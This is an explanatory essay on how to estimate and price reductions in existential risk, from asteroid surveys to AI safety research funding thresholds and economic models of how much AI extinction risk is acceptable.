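
Real asteroid surveys have mostly changed the estimate of the risk rather than the risk itself. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, puts the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers have now tracked nearly all asteroids of that size and found none heading for us, so the estimate for the next hundred years has fallen to about 1 in 150 million.

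Suppose there is a chance p that an asteroid is on course to end humanity. A perfect search will either find it, in which case the estimate jumps to 100%, or find nothing, in which case the estimate falls to zero. The average of these results, weighted by their probabilities, is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

So no one can expect in advance that searching alone will lower the estimate. Searching reduces the risk only if people can act on what they find. If a warning would let them prevent the disaster with probability A, the risk falls from p to p × (1 − A), a reduction of p × A. Newberry assumes that A is 5% for the largest asteroids. Crediting the surveys with the whole hundredfold fall would therefore overstate their effect about twentyfold.

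Estimates can also rise while the danger stays the same. In early 2025, astronomers were tracking 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide. An impact could have severely damaged a local region, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. The estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes this as the highest probability the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% on 19 February, and by 24 February the asteroid-warning network IAWN (2025) put it at 0.004%.

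Scientific American explains why such estimates often rise before they fall. Suppose the Earth takes up a hundredth of the region an asteroid might pass through, so the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shrink the region to a third of its size and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. Once the region shrinks enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. If an observatory counted the three-point drop in February as a risk reduction it had achieved, it would also have to count the rise in January as an increase it had caused.

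Learning to deflect asteroids does change the risk, because it raises A. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft altered the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) offers a "back-of-the envelope guess" that American planetary defence has permanently halved the risk of an impact that devastates the United States. But that is weak evidence about the largest asteroids, because an asteroid ten kilometres wide is about a million times as heavy as one a hundred metres wide.

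### The asteroid survey, input by input

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate how much the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, reduced the risk of extinction. They call asteroid defence a relatively robust example, and few projects against existential risk have better data. Even so, most of their inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
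|---|---|---|
| Cost of the survey to 2012 | $71 million | Published spending figures |
| Chance of an impact by a 10 km asteroid in a century | 1 in 1.5 million | Record of past impacts |
| Chance that such an impact causes extinction | 1% | Assumption |
| Chance that a warning prevents the extinction | 5% | Assumption |
| Expected number of future lives | 10^14, 10^18 or 10^24 | Scenarios for humanity's future |

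The reduction in extinction risk is the product of the three probabilities:

1/1,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 3.3 × 10^-10

This is about one in three billion, or three millionths of a basis point. With 10^18 future lives, which Greaves and MacAskill call their low estimate, the survey saved about 330 million lives in expectation, at 21 cents each. Thorstad reports their result as 14 cents, which the calculation would give if the chance of impact were one in a million. With 10^14 future lives, saving a life costs about $2,100, roughly half the $4,000 it costs with malaria nets.

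The 1% and the 5% are much less certain than the chance of impact. Newberry, who supplied both, notes that scientists disagree about whether even a very large asteroid would kill everyone, since people live in so many different environments. He calls the 5% a "place-holder". He had little evidence for it and was wary of discussing deflection in detail because the information could be dangerous. If each percentage could be ten times too high or too low, the cost per life could be anywhere from $21 to $213,000, assuming 10^14 future lives.

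The cost is also uncertain. Including more recent years, Newberry puts total spending at about $600 million, which raises the cost per life from $2,100 to $18,000. The lower figure may be fairer for extinction risk if the survey had already found almost all of the largest asteroids by 2012, but which figure we use determines whether the survey saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets.

Calculations with so many small numbers are also easy to get wrong. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad makes his own estimate for asteroids at least a kilometre wide. He assumes one impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that an impact causes extinction, and 10^13 future lives. He gets a cost of $7 per life, but that figure leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. With that chance included, his inputs give about 1,700 lives at $42,000 each.

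Newberry also disagrees with Greaves and MacAskill about the value of finding any remaining large asteroids, although they use the same cost, $1.2 billion, and the same probability, 1 in 150 million. Newberry treats that probability as the chance of extinction and assumes that detection would remove all of it, so with 10^14 future lives he gets a cost of just under $1,800 per life. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the chance of an impact and multiply it by the 1% and the 5%, which gives about $3.6 million per life, two thousand times as much.

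### Methods for harder cases

Most existential risks have no record comparable to that of past asteroid impacts. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) reviews ten ways of judging projects in these areas. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wrote the review for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before he posted it.

Researchers can't estimate the effect of one action with a randomised trial, as they would in medicine, because nobody can create spare worlds, protect half of them and count how many survive. Even if this were possible, researchers would need about 20,000 worlds in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in risk from 17% to 16%, and about 200 million in each group for a fall of one basis point.

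A trial also wouldn't show how to divide the credit. If a law needs both a researcher's evidence and a campaigner's lobbying, each can truthfully claim that the law would have failed without them, and adding their claims together counts the law twice. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this double counting by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here the researcher and the campaigner would each get half the credit. Nobody can calculate Shapley values for existential risk, but Sempere suggests approximating them by reducing a project's claimed effect according to how many people or steps its success depends on.

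A more feasible approach is to estimate the chance of success at each step between the project and the reduction in risk. Suppose a team wants to write a safety standard for AI developers. It has a 30% chance of producing a workable standard. If it does, there is a 20% chance that a government adopts it, and if that happens, a 50% chance that developers comply. Compliance would remove 5% of an AI risk that stands at 5%. The expected reduction is:

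0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000075

That is three quarters of a basis point. If all five numbers were too high by a factor of two, the true figure would be 0.02 basis points, and if they were all too low by the same factor, it would be 24. Independent errors partly cancel out, so an error of about a factor of five would be more typical. The estimate can also be wrong because the estimator left something out. Leaving out a necessary step, or the possibility that the government would have adopted someone else's standard, makes the project look better than it is, while leaving out a second route to success makes it look worse.

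Sempere suggests that instead of estimating probabilities, a funder could ask several people how much they value projects relative to one another and place the answers on a common scale. This can expose inconsistencies. For example, someone who thinks project A is worth three times as much as project B, and B four times as much as project C, should think A is worth twelve times as much as C. But the method takes a lot of time, and it is hard to see why people gave the answers they did.

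Funders can also measure intermediate results, such as research papers, meetings with policymakers or people mentored, adjusted for quality. Researchers can sometimes study these experimentally, for example by comparing applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed out. Sempere recommends this approach, along with simple checks on whether an organisation is doing anything at all or is absurdly expensive. He gives only a "maybe" to estimating risk reductions directly.

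### Estimating AI safety research from the top down

Estimating one AI safety researcher's effect on existential risk means multiplying several small probabilities, and the result is too small for most people to judge whether it is plausible. Sempere therefore starts with the whole field. He estimates how much risk all AI safety researchers have removed so far, and divides what they cost by that reduction:

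cost per basis point = people × yearly cost per person × years / basis points removed

He gives a range for each input:

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed | 0.01% (1 basis point) | 2% (200 basis points) | 200 |
| People | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years | 2.3 |

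Combining the most favourable values gives $315,000 per basis point, and the least favourable give $10.5 billion. Sempere's own range is narrower, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, because he treats the inputs as probability distributions, and the four are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

If the inputs vary independently, the amount of risk removed accounts for about two thirds of the spread in the estimate (measured by ratios), and the number of people accounts for most of the rest. Salaries and career lengths hardly matter. The amount of risk removed also has the least evidence behind it. Sempere chose the lower limit because he thought the field's effect was "not completely insignificant", and the upper limit because he was sure the effect was below 5% and thought 2% reasonable. For the number of people, he started from a 2022 count of 100 to 800 full-time workers,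 then allowed for growth and for relevant research done under other names. SoGive's editor suspected that the field had removed more risk than Sempere assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. The editor also thought each person might cost more, which would raise it.

The choice of average matters even more than these inputs. In Sempere's model, the median cost is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion. The mean is so high because in a few of the model's scenarios the field achieved almost nothing, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. Averaging the basis points gained per million dollars instead gives 0.136, or $7.4 million per basis point. A funder who wants to maximise the expected reduction should average this way, because a project that might achieve nothing can waste only the money spent on it.

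The result is an average for past work, and the next researcher might achieve less if others have already taken the best opportunities. Sempere thinks people who come through MATS, a selective training programme for AI safety researchers, are probably at least as cost-effective as the field's average. He counts only the good the field has done, but acknowledges that it may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. If there were a 40% chance that the field raised existential risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected reduction would shrink by four fifths, and each basis point would cost five times as much.

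Greaves and MacAskill estimate the effect of AI safety spending by assuming at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposing that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. At those minimums, the spending would reduce the risk by a tenth of a basis point, which works out to $10 billion per basis point. They regard the assumptions as highly conservative, but admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide them.

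Reducing the risk from other hazards looks far more expensive. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) cites an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk from asteroids. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill combine two of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods to get a risk of 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of it.

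| Project | Cost | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | $71 million | 0.0000033 | $21 trillion |
| Asteroid deflection system | $20 billion | 0.005 | $4 trillion |
| Stronger health systems | $250 billion | 0.0045 | $55 trillion |
| AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | $1 billion | 0.1 | $10 billion |
| AI safety (Sempere) | $63 million–$10.5 billion | 1–200 | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion |

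The two cheapest entries also have the least data behind them. AI may be a much larger danger than asteroids, in which case the same effort could remove far more risk. But past impacts limit how high an estimate of the danger from asteroids can be, and there is no similar check on estimates for AI. Still, a funder who supported only projects with well-measured effects might pay very high prices for very small reductions in risk.

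### What models of AI risk can supply

Chevalier's paper responds to a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones, who concludes that society should devote a substantial fraction of its income to reducing existential risk from AI. Jones values lives at the figure American regulators use and relies on experts' forecasts of the danger. A model like this can show how much is worth spending given the size of the danger and the effect of the spending, but both must be estimated separately. Chevalier observes that the technology for deflecting asteroids is better and more clearly defined than anything yet available for reducing AI risk.

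More detailed models can at least show where a safeguard would act. To estimate the risk from terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, analysts could estimate how many groups would try, how much an AI system would help at each stage, and how many people would die if a group succeeded. A safeguard that stops half of the attempts at one stage would halve the risk if the terrorists had no other route, but would reduce it by only a quarter if half of those it stopped found another way to succeed. Researchers can test some parts of such a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system improves novices' laboratory work, but they can't test whether a pandemic caused this way would end humanity.

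When tests can't measure a number, experts usually have to estimate it. Sempere suggests the Delphi method, in which people write down their estimates and reasons separately, read one another's reasons and then revise. If they do this for each step of a model, they may find that two people who disagree about the final risk disagree about only one step, which further research might settle. The method doesn't ensure that their estimates are right or, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed, that they will agree.

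Nobody has solved the problem of calibration, which means checking such numbers against outcomes. This takes many forecasts when the events are rare. For example, it would take about a thousand to tell whether events a forecaster considers 1% likely happen 1% or 2% of the time.

The problem is worse for the effect of an action, because the effect is the difference between two forecasts and only one of them can ever be checked against what happens. If a government passes an AI law, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. The two forecasts can also differ for reasons other than the law's effect. Governments may be more likely to pass such laws after a frightening accident, so a good forecaster could expect more danger in worlds with the law than in worlds without it, even if the law helps. As with the asteroid survey, news that the law has passed can raise the estimated risk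 while the law itself lowers it.

### False precision and proxies

Sceptics consider numbers like $27 million per basis point falsely precise. That figure rests mainly on one person's feeling that a field has removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk. Sempere accepts much of this criticism. He warns that anyone who estimates these effects directly might not convince other people and might not trust the numbers either. Thorstad adds that the asteroid survey is an unusually favourable case. He argues that most actions have no large, lasting effect on the distant future, so the burden of proof is on those who claim that a particular action does.

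A sceptic could therefore choose projects by proxies, meaning observable things that they expect to accompany lower risk. A funder can count the researchers a programme trains and check the number a year later. But a proxy can improve while the risk stays the same, as when a programme trains researchers who then leave the field. Proxies also don't settle how to compare different kinds of work. If one project trains ten researchers and another persuades a government to inspect laboratories, the funder still has to decide how many researchers an inspection scheme is worth. Scoring both projects on a checklist hides this problem, because a project that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as valuable, as Sempere points out.

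Yet a funder who tries to reduce existential risk by paying for the researchers instead of equally priced inspections is already acting as if the researchers will reduce it by at least as much. Governments make such comparisons too. Chevalier guesses that the American planetary defence programme halved the risk, and calculates that the spending makes sense if an American life is worth about $0.75 million. That is only a tenth of the value Jones uses, which suggests that the United States spends too little. But if the programme removed only 5% of the risk, the implied value would be over $7 million, almost the same as Jones's.

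However, people can often compare projects without an exact estimate. They can work out how effective a project would have to be, then judge whether it meets that threshold. If there are 10^14 future lives at stake, a large impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the Spaceguard Survey costs $71 million, then the survey does more good than malaria nets as long as a warning would prevent at least 2.7% of those extinctions. Someone unsure whether a warning would prevent 5% or 50% of them can still conclude that the survey was worthwhile. If the survey cost $600 million, a warning would have to prevent at least 22.5% of them, and the same person couldn't tell whether it was worthwhile.

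## How large a reduction counts as significant

A significant reduction in existential risk has to be large, compared with either the baseline risk or what the reduction costs. In most research, "significant" instead describes an effect that chance alone would rarely produce. Nobody can show this for a reduction in existential risk, because there is no series of outcomes to test. It would also be a poor standard, since a large enough trial can make a trivial effect statistically significant.

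Comparing a reduction only with the baseline risk can be misleading. Halving the risk from asteroids removes only 0.005 basis points of existential risk, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether it costs $10 million or $20 billion.

### Counting only people alive today

The least controversial way to value a reduction is to ignore future generations. With eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 deaths in expectation. The charity evaluator SoGive treats £5,000 as a good price for saving a life through global health work, and at that rate removing a basis point of risk is worth £4 billion. Halving the asteroid risk is worth £20 million, or about $27 million, so the $20 billion deflection system mentioned earlier would cost about 750 times what the reduction is worth.

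Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts years of life instead of lives. The 7.6 billion people then alive had a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would have cost them about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years altogether. Lewis assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and supposes that spending $1 billion in one year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk:

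0.0001 × 0.01 × 247 billion = 247,000 years of life

That is about $4,000 per year of life. Lewis's own model gives each input a range and produces a somewhat larger benefit of 330,000 years, or about $3,000 each. But his mean cost per year of life is $9,200, because the scenarios where the money achieves little raise the average. He concludes that the work compares well with health care in rich countries but badly with the best global health charities.

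One commenter on Lewis's post, who also counted only living people, reached a much more favourable result. The commenter supposed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. This would save eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each, compared with about $130,000 each on Lewis's inputs. Lewis also supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, but started from a risk a thousandth as large.

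A standard that values only present lives also leaves out existential catastrophes that kill few people. Preventing a permanent dictatorship might be worth a great deal, but it would count for almost nothing under this standard.

### What governments should pay

Rich governments spend far more than £5,000 to save a life. The US Department of Transportation's central value for preventing one death was $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies base such values on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, or on how much extra they earn for dangerous jobs.

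Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply these values to a ten-year programme of pandemic defences, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion. They also expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85% for the decade. The world's population will be under nine billion, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe:

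0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million = about 183,000 American lives

Shulman and Thornley round an intermediate step and get 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion. The programme therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. If the calculation also uses the central value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

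They don't calculate the 0.1 points. Instead, they ask readers to imagine many versions of the present world and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. But the programme would break even at 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the decade's risk.

The pandemic measures don't depend on that judgement. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

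On the cautious assumptions, the US government should pay up to $65 billion to remove one basis point of this kind of risk. But if only a tenth of the catastrophes prevented would have been existential, the programme removes one basis point of existential risk for $400 billion. A donor who cared only about existential risk could probably reduce it much more cheaply elsewhere. The government could still be right to pay, because it would mainly be protecting its living citizens.

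Shulman and Thornley advise against valuing enormous numbers of future lives at the prices governments pay to save lives today, because almost any sacrifice would then pass a cost-benefit test, and voters would reject the policy.

### Counting future people

Counting future people makes the values unmanageably large. Under SoGive's highest estimate of the future population, 5 × 10^55 beings, reducing total risk by one basis point is worth £2.5 × 10^55, while all the money in the world probably comes to less than £10^14.

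Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, thinks such results contain a mistake. Preventing extinction in the next few decades makes a near-worthless future less likely. But Grilo expects that probability to shift mostly to slightly better futures, such as one where humanity dies out a little later, with almost no change in the chance of an astronomically good one. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that preventing someone's death usually adds a lot to their life expectancy, unless they were about to die of something else. The disagreement is therefore about q, the chance of surviving later centuries.

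SoGive also tried to value a basis point of risk per century. It assumed a constant risk per century and a future of 800,000 years and 10^14 beings, and started from Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. To have even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to reduce the risk to about 11 in 10,000 per century, a fall of 1,656 basis points. SoGive valued this reduction at £50 trillion, or about £30 billion per basis point.

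This division gives an average, but on this model almost all of the benefit comes from removing the last few basis points. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving 8,000 centuries is about 10^-633, and removing the first basis point leaves it practically at zero, so that reduction is worth almost nothing. Removing the last basis point supplies about 55% of the gain, or about £27 trillion, and removing the last five supplies 98%. The £30 billion figure also assumes that the risk is reduced in all 8,000 centuries.

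### What funders say they would pay

Donors who specialise in existential risk quote much lower prices. In 2021 Linch, who later proposed the .01% Fund, was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if further research was unlikely to change the estimate much. At $300 million, Linch leaned towards funding urgent projects. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against paying for the work itself but favoured research and seed money. Linch opposed funding anything that cost far more than $10 billion per basis point.

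By September 2022, Linch was describing the range of $100 million to $1 billion as off-the-cuff and suspected that the right figure was higher. Linch also worried that others would repeat the numbers and base large decisions on them.

Some of the estimates draw on one another. SoGive collected answers from Linch and several others, and tentatively adopted their median of $1 billion, or £750 million, as its own standard. Grilo compiled an overlapping list with a median of about $460 million. Sempere mentions an unpublished set of estimates whose author worked backwards from Linch's answer. Linch thought that some people had arrived at similar numbers independently, but the agreement is still weaker evidence than it appears from a list of names.

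Sempere instead tried to find limits from first principles. For the lower limit, he estimates that donors have $3 billion to $15 billion for existential risk, and that the risk is between 7% and 30%. Spending all the money to eliminate all the risk would be a good outcome, so donors should be eager to fund anything that costs less per basis point than that. The mean of his estimates for this limit is $5.4 million per basis point.

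For the upper limit, Sempere imagines a worldwide project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $3 billion per basis point, and Sempere would definitely reject any project that costs more than that per basis point. The lower and upper limits are different kinds of average. Using medians for both gives $4.2 million and $3.2 billion, and using means gives $5.4 million and $6.6 billion.

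But that limit assumes a starting risk of 100%. If the same worldwide effort eliminated a 17% risk, it would cost about $19 billion per basis point, and humanity might still be wise to pay. Shulman and Thornley's programme would also fail Sempere's rule, since it costs $40 billion per basis point even if every catastrophe it prevents would have been existential. The rule makes more sense for a donor with better options than for a government deciding how to protect its citizens.

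An arithmetic error in Sempere's review shows how much these limits can matter. He reports that, under the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, spending $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%, and he converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The first range is below his lower limit, so he would enthusiastically fund a project at that cost. The correct range is several times his median estimate of $27 million per basis point for AI safety research.

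### Comparing with other charities

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked how much existential risk a project would have to remove to be more cost-effective than distributing malaria nets. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. A project that removes 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or one basis point per $670 million, came out about ten times as cost-effective as the nets. By the same calculation, a project that removes one basis point per $6.7 billion roughly matches the nets. That is close to SoGive's £4 billion (about $5.3 billion).

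Rethink Priorities chose a tenfold advantage because its estimates were too imprecise for smaller differences to mean much. The tested projects could also backfire. Several had a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect.

The standard is much stricter if the alternative is improving animals' lives. By Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can suffer, campaigns against cages do almost sixty times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. To match them, a project would have to reduce existential risk by about nine basis points per billion dollars. If chickens' experiences matter far less than those estimates imply, a little over half a basis point per billion dollars is enough.

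### Three different questions

Sempere thinks people often confuse three questions when they put a price on existential risk: how much survival is worth, how much a donor could pay and still do more good than with global health work, and how cheaply the best available projects reduce the risk.

He illustrates the difference with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value through better mental health and productivity. He would pay $6,000 if he had to, but he can buy an excellent pair for less than $500. Similarly, someone who values a basis point at billions of dollars shouldn't pay billions if they can get one from another project for $27 million.

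The funding organisation Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion for saving the world works out to $20 billion per basis point of existential risk reduced. Sempere understands this as the price at which reducing existential risk would beat global health work. It isn't necessarily a good price when cheaper reductions are available.

The table's first row uses Sempere's suggestion that a year of life is worth $50,000 to $100,000, and assumes that eight billion people would each lose 32.5 years.

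| Standard | Price per basis point | What the price is for |
|---|---|---|
| Living people's remaining years | $1.3–2.6 trillion | Value of survival |
| Shulman and Thornley's lowest values | $65 billion* | Value to Americans |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | Beating global health work |
| SoGive, at £5,000 a life | £4 billion | Beating global health work |
| Rethink Priorities | $670 million | Beating malaria nets tenfold |
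| SoGive's proposed standard | £750 million | Choosing between projects |
| Linch | $100 million–$1 billion | Choosing between projects |
| Sempere, AI safety research | $27 million | Choosing between projects |
| Sempere's lower limit | $5.4 million | Funding with enthusiasm |

*For a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

The most a donor with a fixed budget should pay per basis point of risk reduction depends on what else is left to fund. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and projects costing $50 million per basis point can use only $600 million of it. Those projects remove 12 basis points. If the next best projects cost $500 million per basis point, the remaining $400 million removes another 0.8. A donor with only $600 million should turn down the more expensive projects, even though they are just as effective, because the cheaper ones can use the whole budget. A donor who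 expects better opportunities next year might save the money instead.

A small reduction can therefore be worth funding when a much larger one isn't. Removing a tenth of a basis point for $2 million costs $20 million per basis point, which is less than Sempere's median for AI safety research. Removing ten basis points for $100 billion costs $10 billion per basis point, which is more than almost any specialist donor should pay but could be a bargain for a group of governments.

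### How much added risk to accept

A society can face the same choice in reverse, when it has to decide how much extra risk to accept in return for something it wants. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask this about AI that could do all economically valuable work. They suppose that such AI would raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but might kill everyone immediately. If W₀ is the value of a future without the AI and W₁ the value of one where it is safe, the largest acceptable risk p satisfies:

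(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀

p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner measure the benefit of consumption C as:

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

When θ is higher, each extra dollar adds less to the life of someone who is already rich. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which grows without limit. Above 1, the benefit can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. If they discount the future at 3% a year, the largest acceptable risks are:

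| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. On that assumption, a reduction of 28 basis points (0.28 percentage points) is large enough to justify giving up explosive economic growth. (One passage gives the result as 0.0028%, but their table and discussion give 0.28%.) The AI researchers' median answer of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment is about 35 times as high as 0.28%.

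However, the 0.28% result also depends on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner assign zero benefit to consuming the bare minimum needed for survival, the same value they give to being dead. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people already have over 99% of the greatest possible benefit, so AI can add very little. If today's consumption were only 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about 6%.

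The discount rate matters just as much when extinction comes later. With θ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that building an AI that is certain to kill everyone is acceptable, provided it does so at least 196 years after taking control. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date counts for about 0.28% of the future's value. Anyone who thinks people in the 23rd century matter as much as people today should reject that conclusion.

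They also ask how much consumption society should give up each year to make the AI safe. Even with θ at 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This is compatible with tolerating a 45% risk because, at 30% growth, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years despite the cut.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the lives of people who already exist, and accepts far more risk. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligent AI, and would have about 1,400 if it cured ageing. Launching it raises their life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

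(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year also lowers the limit, from 97% to about 44%, assuming a constant yearly chance of death.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching superintelligence at a 97% risk. In later models he allows the risk to fall while researchers work on safety, and he usually finds that the best delay is a few years at most. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström still regards the paper as a case for rushing towards superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

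A delay has to reduce risk far more to be worthwhile if future generations are left out. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If there is a 20% risk that superintelligence kills everyone, waiting a year is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers that risk by about 55 basis points. In 2003, when he counted everyone who might ever live, Bostrom thought that lowering the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by only a hundred-thousandth of a basis point.
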